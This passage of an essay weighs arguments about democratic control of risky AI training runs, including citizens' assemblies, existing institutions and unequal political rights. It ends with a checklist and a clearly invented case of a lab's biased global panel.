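Critics also point to central banks. Many countries don't let elected politicians set interest rates, because a government facing an election might cut them and cause inflation later. This arrangement seems to work better than letting voters or their representatives decide. But in many of these countries, elected politicians set the goal, such as stable prices, and the bank's experts choose the rate that should achieve it. An assembly that sets a limit on risk and leaves the measurement to specialists would divide the work in much the same way.

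Cremer and Kemp also claim that democracies decide better because they bring together people who think differently. They cite work by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers outperformed groups of individually better ones. They also expect voters to restrain risky decisions, since few people would tolerate a risk of their own death for the sake of an abstract calculation. They acknowledge complaints that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Excessive caution about AI could also lead to deaths, but people could still change their minds.

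The complaint that democracy is slow is harder to dismiss. Annette Zimmermann, who is writing a book on democratizing AI, reports in Publix that people keep raising it, along with worries about misinformation and voters who ignore experts, and agrees that democratic institutions are highly imperfect. Ovadya and colleagues answer that consultation needn't be slow if somebody invests in doing it well, and that companies can adopt a new process faster than governments can pass a law. Setting limits in advance also removes much of the problem, because nobody has to consult an assembly during an emergency. Governments can also act too fast, as the passage of the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks suggests.

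### Whether existing institutions are enough

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, accepts that AI should come under democratic control but opposes involving more people in more decisions about it. Himmelreich argues, among other things, that wider participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral oversights of its own. Himmelreich would rather make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

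This is persuasive for most uses of AI. A city that wants to use an algorithm to check welfare claims already has a council, courts and officials whom voters can reach, and attending another series of meetings would take time that poor people may not have. For dangerous training runs, the proposal might mean an AI regulator that publishes its evidence, hears objections and answers to a legislature. A good regulator of this kind would probably prevent more harm than a single assembly.

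The charge of duplication is much weaker when a risk crosses every border, because no existing institution answers to everyone it would affect. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision burdens other people, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Most decisions about AI don't meet all three conditions, but a decision to start a training run that could kill everyone does. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* raises another problem with relying on existing institutions, because AI already influences the democratic processes meant to control it. If voters learn about AI risk mainly from AI systems, a company's products could shape the opinions meant to restrain the company.

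Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer critics such as Himmelreich by arguing that participation matters even when it doesn't improve the result. Listening to people is part of treating them as equals, and it counts only if the decision-maker is willing to take them seriously. They describe an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide up goods. People thought the process was fairer when they could discuss the division and change it, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that the participants may have found that the algorithm's division was already the best available. The experiment involved small groups who could talk to each other, and nobody can listen to eight billion people in that way, but a global assembly could listen to its members and to objections that other people send in.

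The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal hold, as Wielinga and Buijsman report, that global AI governance needs legitimacy and that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy. A company that made every decision about AI safety correctly would therefore still lack legitimacy, because the people under its power had never authorized it. Erman and Furendal also think that fairness covers how the world shares the benefits and burdens of AI, as well as how AI systems treat individuals, and that just governance has to extend to basic institutions beyond AI itself. They offer these as conditions that any theory should meet, not as a plan for a particular institution. The conditions suggest that an assembly should consider how the gains from a training run would be shared, as well as whether the run may go ahead. Members might accept a small risk if everyone had a guaranteed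 share of the gains, but refuse the same risk if shareholders kept nearly all of them.

### Whether existential risk could justify unequal political rights

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, ask whether the danger of extinction is a reason to stop requiring equal votes. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles for their society without knowing which generation they belong to, so they would want earlier generations to have followed principles that kept humanity alive. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes equal votes and equal access to public office, but Porter and Gibbons think these people have a significant reason not to.

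Their reason is that democracies have three weaknesses. Learning about politics takes a lot of time and a single vote changes almost nothing, so most voters stay ignorant. For much the same reason, voters have little incentive to think carefully about the evidence they do have. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that people can see soon. Porter and Gibbons compare us to someone at a racetrack who has no time to study the field but sees one horse hobble past with three legs in casts. He doesn't know which horse will win, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

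They conclude that societies should be free to experiment with systems that protect every other basic liberty but distribute political power unequally, for example by giving better-informed voters more influence. They don't claim to know that any such system would do better than democracy, and they accept that other considerations, such as self-respect, might outweigh their argument. They also recognize that today's democracies do better than today's autocracies, though they suspect this is largely because of liberal institutions.

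The argument fits AI less well than it fits asteroids. Porter and Gibbons say that most existential risks are remote, unlikely and complicated. AI is complicated, but Hubinger put the chance that it kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If he is right, even a politician who thinks only about the next few elections has reason to worry.

Political experiments are also a poor way to learn about extinction. As Porter and Gibbons admit, nobody can compare political systems by waiting to see which one survives, so we would have to judge them by how well they handle other long-term problems, which could take decades. An experiment that gave power to a few people might also be impossible to end if they used advanced AI to stay in power, and Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe.

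Their argument also doesn't support leaving the decision to AI companies. It permits unequal power only where those with less power benefit, and investors don't choose a chief executive for their ability to protect a nurse in Manila. The argument gives more support to citizens' assemblies. Porter and Gibbons define democracy by equal and universal voting, so decision-making by people chosen by lottery is one of the non-democratic alternatives they would allow. They suspect that randomly selected chambers would be among the best reforms for countering ignorance and irrationality, because members hear from experts and have time to deliberate.

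They have two doubts about such chambers. The first is that the proposed chambers would mostly just give advice, which is a reason to give them more power. The second is that a chamber might do better if it screened out especially ignorant or irrational people. But the people best qualified to write a screening test on AI would often be those who build AI or used to, and they could easily treat disagreement with them as ignorance. Teaching everyone drawn by lot seems safer than excluding those who start out knowing least.

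### A checklist for claims that humanity has been consulted

If public approval becomes valuable, companies and governments will want to announce that they have it. Ovadya and colleagues list many questions for assessing a democratic process, such as whether outsiders can verify how it worked and whether the authority has committed itself to the result. The shorter list below focuses on what matters most when the decision could kill everyone.

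| What to ask | How failure shows |
|---|---|
| Who set the question? | The developer wrote it, or the wording takes for granted that the project will happen |
| Who could be drawn? | The announcement gives the number of members and countries but doesn't mention who had no chance of selection |
| Who spoke for people not yet born? | Nobody did, or the developer chose the only advocate |
| What evidence did the members hear? | All the risk estimates came from the developer, or members had no chance to question its critics |
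| Was "do not build" an option? | Members could choose only how or when to build |
| What did the decision-maker have to do with the answer? | Nobody can point to a commitment, made before the vote, about what would follow a no |

A good score on one item can't make up for failure on another. A perfect lottery doesn't help if nobody could vote against building. Most of the answers are in documents that an honest organizer could publish, including the invitation, the briefing materials and earlier drafts of the question. Dates are especially useful because a developer that signed contracts for the project before the members met had probably made up its mind.

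### An invented case

In this invented case, a lab reports that a global panel of 1,000 people has approved a training run with an estimated 1% risk of catastrophe. The lab says the members came from 70 countries, met online for two days and backed the run by 62% to 38%.

The lab wrote the question itself, asking members when it should start the run "so that less careful developers do not take the lead", and offered two answers, now or in six months. The 62% who supposedly approved the run had chosen to start now. By the same reasoning, the lab could have claimed 100% approval, because the people who chose to wait six months were also choosing a date for the run. Members who thought that no company should do this had no way to say so.

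All 1,000 were users of the lab's chatbot who had accepted an invitation that appeared on their screens. People who are offline or use another company's chatbot had no chance of selection, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about three percentage points, doesn't apply, however many countries the members came from. One of the lab's employees spoke on behalf of future generations, giving a ten-minute talk about the diseases they would no longer suffer from. Nobody argued that future generations might prefer a later and safer start, or that there might not be any.

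The 1% estimate came from the lab's own safety team. Two outside groups had put the risk at 0.2% and 8%, but the members saw neither figure. Their briefing described the run as "99% safe". An independent organizer could have asked each member, before showing any estimates, for the highest risk of human extinction they would accept. If most had answered 1 in 10,000, their later support for a run 100 times as dangerous would suggest that they had misunderstood the question or felt pressure to agree.

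Finally, the lab had promised only to "listen carefully", and it had ordered the computer chips two months before the panel met. The panel fails all six items, and the lab has learned only which of two start dates some of its users prefer.

Suppose instead that an independent body had written the question and drawn the 1,000 members by worldwide lottery. The members heard all three estimates, questioned the lab and its critics, and listened to two advocates for future people who disagreed with each other. They could vote to ban the run permanently, and the lab had signed a contract to cancel it if they did. If 62% still approved, that would be evidence of what informed people are willing to risk, and governments should take it seriously. But 380 members would have refused. If the sample was representative, those members stand for about 3.1 billion people, and the majority can't consent to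 a 1% risk of death on their behalf.

A refusal would count for more than an approval, even from a flawed panel. Suppose the lab had kept its own users, its own estimate and its optimistic briefing, but had allowed a vote against the run, and 62% had voted against it. Because the flaws all favored the lab, a better process would probably have produced an even larger majority against. Anyone using the checklist should therefore ask which way each failure pushed the result. A no vote from a panel recruited by campaigners against AI would deserve the same suspicion as a yes vote from the lab's panel.
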